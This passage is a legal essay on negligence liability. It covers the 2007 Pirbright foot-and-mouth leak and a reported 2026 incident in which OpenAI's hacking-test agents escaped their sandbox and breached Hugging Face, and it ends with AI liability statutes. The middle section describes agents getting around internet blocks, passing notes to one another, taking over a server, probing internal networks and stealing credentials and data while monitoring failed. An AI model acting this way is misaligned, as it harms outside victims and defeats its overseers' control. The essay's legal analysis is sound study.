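On 3 August 2007 scientists at Pirbright confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle from a farm a few kilometres away. By the next day they had identified a strain that existed in Britain only at Pirbright. Anderson (2008), in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, describes what followed. The government banned livestock movements throughout Great Britain within hours of the first result. Officials declared the outbreak over on 8 September, but another case appeared four days later. The disease reached eight farms in all, and the authorities killed 2,160 animals. The last European export restrictions ended on 31 December.

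Two main organisations shared the site. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, used small amounts of foot-and-mouth virus. Merial, a private company, grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. Merial treated its liquid waste with citric acid and sent it through a pipe to a shared plant, where caustic soda was supposed to kill any remaining virus. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, calculated that even if the acid had destroyed 99.99 per cent of the virus in the waste, a billion infectious units from two July batches would still have entered the pipe.

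The pipe therefore had to be watertight, but the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) reports cracks, tree roots growing into the pipework and unsealed manholes. HSE thought the virus had probably leaked into the soil, perhaps helped by heavy rain in July, and that construction vehicles had then carried it along a road past the first infected farm.

According to Spratt, the Institute, Merial and the environment department (Defra), which licensed them both, had been discussing replacing the pipes since 2003. Progress was slow, partly because of the cost and partly because they had not agreed how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for. In 2004 Defra wrote to Merial that its treated waste might still be contaminated. Merial's site director agreed that live virus was probably entering the pipe, but the Institute's biological safety officer did not know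 this. No court decided whether any of them was negligent, but a claimant would have had very strong evidence that the danger was known before the escape.

It was much harder to prove which organisation the virus had come from. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five points in its genetic sequence and from the Institute's at six, and a gap of one was too small to identify the source. Spratt thought Merial's waste was the most likely source but stressed that no experiment had shown live virus leaking from the pipes.

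### Which farmers got paid

Fourteen farmers sued the Institute, Merial and Defra in October 2008. Seven of them had lost animals to the cull. The Institute and Merial settled with those seven the working day before a hearing in February 2009, paying their claims in full without admitting liability. The High Court of Justice's *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (2009) shows that both thought the claims were inflated, and that each defendant believed any liability lay with the others. Because the Institute and Merial settled together, the seven farmers never had to prove whose virus it was.

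The other seven farmers had land as far away as Yorkshire, Cumbria and Wales, as FarmingUK's *Foot-and-mouth cash demand fails* reports, and none of their animals had died in the cull. They claimed for sales they could not make, extra feed, lost milk and disrupted breeding. Mr Justice Tugendhat assumed that the defendants had been negligent and still dismissed the claims, on 31 March 2009. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009) sets out his reasoning. (Its barristers represented the Institute.)

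Most of the losses were purely economic, and earlier cases had ruled out recovering those. The farmers had a better argument about animals that had grown too fat or too thin while they waited to go to market. Tugendhat accepted that this might count as physical damage. But the movement ban, not the virus, had caused it, and the ban affected every livestock farmer in Great Britain. If these farmers could recover, he saw no principled way to refuse hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers, whose claims Widgery had rejected more than 40 years earlier. He applied the same limit to the farmers' claims under *Rylands v Fletcher*, so strict liability did not help them either.

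### How much of the cost fell outside the duty

Defra put its own costs at £47 million and the livestock industry's at £100 million, according to Anderson. Suppose that each of the 2,160 dead animals represented a loss of £5,000 to its owner, including lost production. This is probably generous, since more than half of them were pigs. The losses within the duty would then be

2,160 × £5,000 = £10.8 million,

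which is about 7 per cent of the £147 million total. The other 93 per cent would fall on taxpayers and on businesses that could not sue successfully, even if they proved carelessness.

This also weakens the incentive to repair a drain. Suppose new pipes would cost £500,000 a year and remove a 1 in 100 annual chance of an outbreak like this one. The expected loss is £1.47 million a year, so the pipes are well worth buying under the Hand test. But the operators would expect to pay only £108,000 a year in damages, so they would save almost £400,000 a year by keeping the old pipes. The judgment-proof problem has a similar effect, but here the incentive is weak even for a rich defendant such as Merial, whose sales exceeded $2 billion in 2006.

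The Pirbright escape could have caused far greater losses. The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, which probably started with imported meat, cost Britain about £8 billion. Anderson counts at least 14 outbreaks since 1960 that began with escapes from research or vaccine facilities, so another epidemic on that scale could well start in a laboratory.

### For and against the rule

The judges support the rule mainly because they fear unlimited liability. Almost anyone might lose money from a national ban, whereas a broken pipe can infect only a limited number of animals. Under the rule, people can also know in advance who can sue, which Tugendhat thought important.

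Economists have another reason to support the rule against claims for pure economic loss, because private losses can exaggerate the harm to the country. A family that cancels a farm holiday may spend the money at the seaside instead. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) puts the cost of the 2001 epidemic to agriculture and tourism at £5 billion, but cites a Treasury estimate that the net economic effect was less than £2 billion. A laboratory that had to compensate everyone who lost money, and could not collect from the businesses that gained, would pay for more harm than it had done. This is a good reason to limit these claims but not to exclude them all, because much of the loss to the country was real.

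Australian courts allow some claims for purely economic loss. In *Perre v Apand Pty Ltd* (1999), a company had carelessly introduced a potato disease onto one farm in South Australia. Western Australia then refused potatoes grown nearby, including those from healthy crops. The High Court of Australia held that the company owed the growers of the healthy crops a duty of care, because they belonged to a limited group that the company could have identified and had no practical way to protect themselves. On that reasoning, farmers inside the 10-kilometre surveillance zone around Pirbright might have had a claim, but a hill farmer in Cumbria would have found it much harder to establish one.

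### If the virus infected people

A human pandemic would be different because the largest losses would be deaths and illnesses, which a duty of care normally covers. The Pirbright cases would still exclude most claims from restaurants and airlines that had to close. They might also exclude a claim by a patient whose operation was cancelled during a lockdown, since the patient's injury, like the harm to the fattened cattle, would result from the government's response.

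If an escaped virus caused a human pandemic, the losses within the duty would be too large for the laboratory to pay. At the £1.34 million that HSE used for each death prevented, a million deaths amount to £1.34 trillion, more than a thousand times Merial's annual sales. English courts usually award far less than that for a death, but even a tenth of it would bankrupt almost any laboratory. The defendant's assets would therefore limit the damages paid, whereas for foot-and-mouth disease the limit on the duty keeps them small.

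Few claimants would get that far, because they would first have to prove where the virus came from. The Pirbright investigators were tracing a known strain that was not thought to be circulating in nature, and they had samples from every suspect and full access to the site. They finished in four weeks but could not say which organisation was responsible. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* quotes Spratt's warning that such inquiries will usually be inconclusive unless there has been a gross safety failure. It also mentions a fatal escape of smallpox from a Birmingham laboratory in 1978. Proving the source would be much harder if the virus were new and the laboratory were abroad and refused to share its records.

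Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 spread naturally from animals to people or came from a laboratory accident. In 2020 the state of Missouri sued China, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and other Chinese bodies, accusing them of carelessness and of carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. In January 2024 a federal appeals court held that these claims could not proceed because foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. It allowed only a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, which did not depend on where the virus came from. China did not defend that claim, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion.

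### Licences and containment levels

Since damages were such a weak incentive at Pirbright, the public depended mainly on regulation. British regulators sort viruses and bacteria that infect people into four hazard groups, and the most dangerous require the strictest containment. Animal diseases have a separate scale, also from 1 to 4, and foot-and-mouth virus is in the top category. A laboratory needed a licence from Defra to work with it, usually for five years. (American laboratories also have four biosafety levels, and must register with the federal government to hold certain dangerous pathogens.)

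Spratt notes that British laboratories working with human pathogens at the two highest containment levels had to sterilise liquid waste with heat before releasing it. Pirbright's main laboratories, which came under separate rules for animal pathogens, could rely on chemicals and a sealed pipe. If they had followed the rules for human pathogens, a leaking pipe would probably have been harmless.

Defra also had a conflict of interest, because it was both the Institute's regulator and its largest customer. It inspected the site about once a year, but Anderson found that it did not test the equipment during these inspections. Defra's inspector knew that live virus was probably entering the drains and relied on the caustic soda to kill it. The department's senior managers were never told about the risk. The leak cost £147 million, and the maximum fine for breaching a licence was £5,000.

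After the outbreak, HSE took over inspection and enforcement, and the government made Merial's new licence conditional on better drains. On 19 November, less than two weeks after Merial was allowed to restart production, a faulty valve released live virus into the drains again, but the repaired pipes contained it. The Institute said that nobody had told it Merial had restarted, although the licence required the two to share information.

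### Making laboratories insure

In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed that laboratories bear more of the risk of experiments that could make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. A laboratory would either buy liability insurance or have the expected cost of an accident added to the price of its research grant. Funders would then have a reason to choose safer experiments, and insurers would have a reason to inspect safeguards such as drains. For the scheme to work in Britain, a statute would also have to define which losses a laboratory must compensate. Otherwise, even a strictly liable laboratory would owe the farmers in Cumbria no more than Merial did.

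To set a premium for research on dangerous flu viruses, an insurer would need to estimate the risk, and experts' estimates are too far apart for that. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year's work on a dangerous, contagious flu virus in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such work, replied that an escape of this kind should happen less than once in 33 billion years. A figure that low is only as reliable as the argument behind it, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders. Foot-and-mouth laboratories would be easier to insure, because 14 known outbreaks provide at least a rough accident record.

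Another objection is that research on dangerous viruses benefits people who never pay for it. Pirbright's scientists, for example, helped to contain the outbreak that had started at their own site. Laboratories that had to pay for all the harm they caused but received nothing for most of the good they did might abandon useful work or move it to a country with weaker rules. Insurance is a particular difficulty for public laboratories. Spratt blamed the poor state of the Institute's buildings and pipes partly on a lack of money, and a premium paid from the same budget could have left even less for repairs. The government would have to fund the premium separately, and the main benefit would be to show ministers how much an unsafe laboratory was costing them.

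Liability could also discourage staff from reporting mistakes. Spratt found that workers at Pirbright logged minor accidents, apparently without anyone blaming them. If an insurer raised the premium after every report, staff might report fewer accidents, so a compulsory insurance scheme would do better to base premiums on inspections.

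## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had told them to do. OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack, whereas the Pirbright investigators never proved which organisation the virus had come from.

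As far as anyone knows, the attack injured nobody and did only modest damage. It was a near miss, but OpenAI has published enough about it to work through a negligence claim element by element.

### Two months of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability.

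Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

By then, agents had been getting around their restrictions for two months, in both training and tests. The table is based on OpenAI's own account.

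| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get past a block on internet access, and began leaving notes for one another on an internal server | No response mentioned |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | A team noticed some of this at about that time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | An alarm went off, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
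| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, over which they had gained administrator control | Staff took it offline, removed a shared password and blocked the flaws they had found |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again, through a different flaw | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |

The agents got in by combining login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online with previously unknown weaknesses in the company's systems. They took internal passwords, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets, all apparently related to tests of AI models. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace passwords but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to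 *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) has said publicly that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

The research organisation METR later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

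Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI staff investigated some other agents after an internal alarm. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably looking at the same incident. That was a week after the intrusion ended and 12 days after the agents had reached the internet.

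California's attorney general gives a different account, alleging that OpenAI itself said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. In both accounts, OpenAI's monitoring failed during the attack.

### Did OpenAI owe Hugging Face a duty?

If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, a court would easily find a duty of care. But Hugging Face's losses were staff time and repair costs, which a court might classify as pure economic loss. The cattle auctioneers in the Pirbright case lost because their claim was for that kind of loss. California's highest court ruled similarly in 2019, holding that businesses near a leaking gas storage site could not recover lost profits in negligence.

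Hugging Face has a better claim than the auctioneers had. The agents broke into its own servers and changed how they ran, so it is closer to a farmer whose cattle caught the disease. Allowing a claim by the owner of a hacked system also would not mean allowing claims by everyone who lost money. But courts have not settled whether interfering with software counts as damage to property when the machine still works after a rebuild. Customers whose data the agents merely copied would find it even harder to show damage, since they still have the data.

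### Breach: what OpenAI knew and could have done

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The warning about hindsight, fair in most disaster cases, helps OpenAI less here because its alarms went off before the attack. To prove foreseeability, a claimant would have to show that the kind of harm was predictable, but not the particular flaw the agents used. Agents had already got onto the internet without permission on 26 May and used Hugging Face users' exposed logins that day, though OpenAI does not say that anyone noticed the use of the logins at the time.

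OpenAI's best reply is that it repaired the server in early July, and the agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody knew about. It also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time that the agents were exchanging messages. But courts generally treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, so a failure to pass on a warning is more likely to count against OpenAI than to excuse it.

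Several precautions could have worked against an unknown flaw:

- Stopping the test on 27 June, or suspending it for longer than two days in July.
- Monitoring the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI already did this for some agents that wrote code for its staff, but not consistently for research tests. It says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
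- Giving the agents the standard instructions that its commercial coding agents receive. In preliminary experiments after the attack, these cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 per cent of what it had been.
- Removing tasks that might be impossible. The people who built ExploitGym had said that some of them might be.

Nobody has published what these would have cost, but the Hand test shows what a court would need to know. Suppose a longer suspension would have cost OpenAI $10 million in delayed research and cut the chance of an escape from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. It was worth doing if

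$10 million < 0.4 × L,

which means an average loss of more than $25 million per escape. Hugging Face's repair bill may well be smaller than that. However, L has to cover everything that a reasonable company would have feared from hundreds of agents hacking on the open internet, including a worse choice of victim. Monitoring is an easier case. If it had cost $1 million and worked equally well, an average loss of $2.5 million would have justified it.

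A claimant could not use OpenAI's improvements since July to prove negligence. California's rules of evidence exclude repairs made after an accident for that purpose, so that companies are not discouraged from making them. The rules do allow such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible.

### Custom among a handful of firms

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The claim has some support, since Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed in the same month that its models had got into the live systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) discuss the two companies' disclosures together in *AI Gone Rogue*.

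Industry custom is a weak defence here. Judge Hand held in *The T. J. Hooper* that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting precautions, and a few competitors who have run such tests for a few years barely amount to a trade. Their practices may be similar because they are all rushing. A jury could instead compare the sandbox with OpenAI's commercial products, which had safeguards that the company left out of its tests. TEPCO was open to the same criticism because it had made some rooms at Fukushima watertight and left others exposed. OpenAI had a reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, since they would spoil a test of hacking, but that doesn't explain why nobody was watching the test.

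In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, the law professor Porcaro (2026) prefers strict liability to negligence, which he worries would force juries to understand cutting-edge research before they could decide what reasonable care required. His worry seems right for many AI accidents, but a juror doesn't need training in computer science to judge a company that let a test continue after hearing an alarm.

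### Can a company blame its AI?

Causation would be simpler to prove than it was for the cancer patients at Three Mile Island. Both companies kept detailed records, and a claimant could use OpenAI's statement about monitoring to argue that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the breach. OpenAI could answer that the monitoring system it describes did not exist in July. The claimant would then have to show that a simpler system, or a longer suspension, would have prevented the breach.

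Under a Californian law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. A developer therefore cannot argue that an agent's unplanned act breaks the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. The claimant must still prove duty, breach and the other elements of negligence.

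OpenAI might have more success arguing that others were partly at fault. Some Hugging Face users had left their login details in public view, and Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses. California reduces damages in proportion to the claimant's fault, much as Hand would have made the owner of the *Anna C* bear part of the loss when the barge sank. But it is hard to call Hugging Face careless for having flaws that nobody had discovered, especially when it detected the intrusion before OpenAI did.

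Punitive damages look unlikely. California allows them against a company only when an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in or approved the misconduct. On-call staff made the decision to continue on 27 June, so a claimant would face much the same obstacle that protected BP from punitive damages.

### Why hacking law fits badly

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents had no authorisation to access Hugging Face's systems, but no person at OpenAI intended them to do so. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the same conduct by a human would be a crime, but that whether it is one is a more complex question when an agent chose it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September that lawmakers had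 written the intent requirement for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Prosecutors could try to show that somebody knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. The closest evidence is the decision of 27 June, but it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes the same difficulty with a hypothetical trading agent that breaks the law unprompted, where the people responsible for the agent were at worst negligent.

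The Act also lets victims sue for damages, but not for the negligent design of software. A company whose attacker was merely careless therefore needs another basis for suing, and negligence is the obvious one because it does not require intent. Congress could make careless hacking a crime, but an ordinary programmer whose faulty software accessed the wrong system might then face prosecution.

### The lawsuits over the intrusion

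There were no reports by early December 2026 that Hugging Face had sued. Its chief executive had thanked OpenAI for its cooperation. Two other parties did sue, both in San Francisco Superior Court, but neither relied mainly on negligence.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed its complaint in late September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the order LASST wants. The complaint relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission. LASST says OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, and it cites the law that stops a company from blaming its AI. That law only removes a defence, so LASST may still have to prove that OpenAI itself had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

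California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the community's safety or comfort. These claims avoid the problem of pure economic loss. They also allow a judge to order safer testing before anything worse happens, which an award of damages to Hugging Face would not require.

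*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state also wants the profits from the practices it objects to and $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if a court counted every customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The order to change its testing probably matters more than either amount.

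Neither case had produced a reported ruling on OpenAI's liability by early December.

### What courts have decided about AI developers

Most of the existing rulings come from lawsuits over chatbots. They concern individual deaths and injuries rather than catastrophes. None of the rulings described here decided after a trial whether a developer had been careful enough.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in Florida in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. She sued the company and Google, which had ties to it. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, including negligence. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by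 an LLM are speech" (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*). She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism.

A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia's case could proceed. In July 2025 she refused to let the companies appeal early, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what Character.AI was required to do.

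In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, claiming wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI mainly disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's filing, which states that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that Raine had shown signs of risk for several years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In February 2026 a Californian court grouped his case with others, twelve in all, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). No verdict had been reported by early December.

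Other rulings in 2026 were procedural or temporary:

- In April the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a lawsuit over a murder and suicide while a similar case went ahead in a state court (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). He noted that a claim of failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that a risk to other people may differ from a risk of self-harm (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).
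- In the same month a Californian judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for about three weeks, until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A ruling on those arguments would be more relevant to catastrophes than the suicide cases are, because a terrorist who used a model to plan an attack would raise the same issue with many more victims.

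Some of this applies to the Hugging Face attack. *Garcia* suggests that a developer cannot count on a free speech defense to end a negligence claim at the outset, and that defense would be even weaker for an agent that breaks into a server. The stalking order is a small example of a court making a developer take a precaution before anyone proves harm at trial.

The bereaved parents' lawsuits are a poor guide to how Hugging Face would fare on duty and causation. The parents have a stronger starting position on duty because they are suing over deaths. But causation is harder for them, since they must prove why a person took his own life, whereas no human decision stood between OpenAI's test and the intrusion. None of these cases shows what happens when a developer cannot pay.

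*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) finds few precedents on how careful AI companies must be, while senior members of the Trump administration are recommending existing liability law instead of new rules. A developer therefore has little to guide its decision about how much to spend on a sandbox.

### What a near miss can teach

Damages for a near miss are small because they depend on the harm that happened. Suppose that an agent's escape usually costs its victims $5 million, but that one in a thousand costs $10 billion. The average cost is then about $15 million, so a company should be willing to pay $10 million to prevent an escape. A company that judged the danger by the claims it had already paid would refuse to spend more than $5 million. It might not discover its mistake for a long time, because even after 80 escapes there would be a 92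 per cent chance that none had cost $10 billion.

Courts avoid this mistake because they ask what harm a reasonable company would have feared. A solvent company that caused the $10 billion loss would also have to pay for it. But a careless company that has paid only for small losses learns to underestimate the risk, as the people who assessed the Nimrod did after 30 years of safe flying.

OpenAI did face consequences other than damages. It shut down the research model and stopped related training in July, and fifteen states demanded answers in August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). These consequences may well outweigh any damages Hugging Face could recover, but they resulted from publicity, and OpenAI might have avoided them if the agents had targeted a victim that never noticed the intrusion.

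The more lasting effect of a near miss is on the next case, where it helps show that the harm was foreseeable. In Bolton v Stone, Bessie Stone's lawyers could point to only a few earlier cricket balls. Anyone harmed by an escaped agent in 2027 will be able to cite OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's disclosure and the 80 incidents. They could use this evidence against other developers as well as OpenAI, because a reasonable developer would have read about them. After July 2026, it is hard to see how any company that tests hacking agents could call such an escape far-fetched.

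The same record gives developers a reason to write less down. OpenAI's account of May and June is the best evidence against the company, and claimants would have had much less to work with if OpenAI had been more secretive. Bonta already complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the incident independently, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review left out the earlier warnings, which matter most to a negligence claim.

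## Statutes and bills on AI developers' liability

Negligence law already applies to AI developers, so legislators can keep the standard of reasonable care, define it more precisely, weaken it or replace it. American legislators have proposed all of these since 2024, and the Hugging Face intrusion prompted a burst of federal bills in autumn 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have become law, but neither specifies how careful a developer has to be.

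### California's vetoed duty of care

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have written the negligence standard into a statute. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Its central duty was "to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm (quoted in Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that did something criminal with little human oversight.

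Earlier drafts had required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no such risk. Wiener changed this to "reasonable care" in August 2024, after criticism from Anthropic and others. The change shifted the requirement from the model's safety to the developer's conduct. Under the earlier wording, a developer that did not know how likely a catastrophe was might have been unable to give the assurance, and so unable to release the model, however hard it had worked. Under the new wording, it could release the model once it had run the tests and taken the precautions that a sensible company would. The earlier wording was closer to a British safety case, where uncertainty counts against the operator.

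Opponents still objected that the bill was too vague to follow, because there were few accepted tests for dangerous capabilities. Choi gives this kind of objection some weight. He thinks reasonableness is a poor standard where experts are deeply divided, and notes that long efforts to define reasonable software development have failed. He is more hopeful about AI, because a fairly small group of developers uses similar methods.

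However, developers already owed a vague duty of reasonable care, and as Choi points out, courts don't need a statute to hear negligence claims against them. The bill would have made the duty somewhat clearer than it is in an ordinary negligence case, where the jury gets no list of considerations. It listed four as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

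The bill would mainly have added enforcement by the state. California's attorney general could have sued over a breach that posed an imminent threat to public safety, without waiting for a disaster. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which is $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its scope, not its standard of care. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

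### Safety plans and incident reports

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. Its reference to due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" is in the findings, which explain why the legislature acted and impose no duties. The binding sections require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The plan must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and takes account of national and international standards.

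Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but many near misses may still go unreported.

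Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that skips a promised $50 million precaution and pays the maximum penalty for one violation still saves $49 million. A lawsuit by victims could well be a bigger threat to the developer than the penalty.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The final version omits the ban. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

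### How a safety plan becomes evidence

A published plan can still matter a great deal in a negligence case. A company's own rules do not fix the standard of care, but a jury can consider them, much as Judge Barbier considered BP's best practices when he faulted the company for skipping the cement log. Suppose a developer promises in its plan to stop any test in which an agent gets onto the internet without permission, but staff let such a test continue. The jury would have little need to work out what a sensible company would have done, because the developer's own plan was to stop the test.

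The claimant may have an even stronger argument in California. Under the state's Evidence Code, a defendant is presumed negligent if it broke a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its plan, so a developer that breaks its plan also breaks the statute. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable company trying to obey the law would have done. It could also argue that SB 53 is a disclosure law and was never meant to set a standard of care. This argument has some force, because the legislature tried to impose a duty of care a year earlier and left it out of SB 53.

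A developer with a demanding plan gives claimants more to use against it, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less. Publication partly counteracts this incentive because it lets anyone compare the plans. If four developers promise to monitor their agents during hacking tests and the fifth promises nothing, an expert witness can point that out.

Voluntary standards can also serve as evidence. Choi expects that a useful set of AI safety standards would help courts recognise carelessness, and that following them would be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. Existing standards are often too general to serve this purpose. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists principles such as safety, fairness and privacy but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". NIST also acknowledges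 that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure the risks. A developer could follow such a framework and still run its tests in a poorly secured sandbox.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state legislators would offer legal protection to companies that follow risk management practices like NIST's. This would give companies certainty, but it makes sense only if the standard is specific enough that a company could fail to meet it.

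On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a White House document that described "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt, and President Trump called their commitment "morally binding", Roll Call reported. The commitment has no legal force, but a claimant could cite the document in court as the signatories' own view of what a responsible developer does.

Choi suggests that courts could instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. A doctor who follows a recognised school of thought is not negligent just because other doctors disagree. Applying this standard to AI would leave room for different approaches in a fast-moving field, and developers would have to explain in court what their custom was. Choi thinks courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. But the approach would largely abandon the rule in *The T. J. Hooper*,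 which seems unwise for an industry with so few companies.

### Illinois and the shield for careless developers

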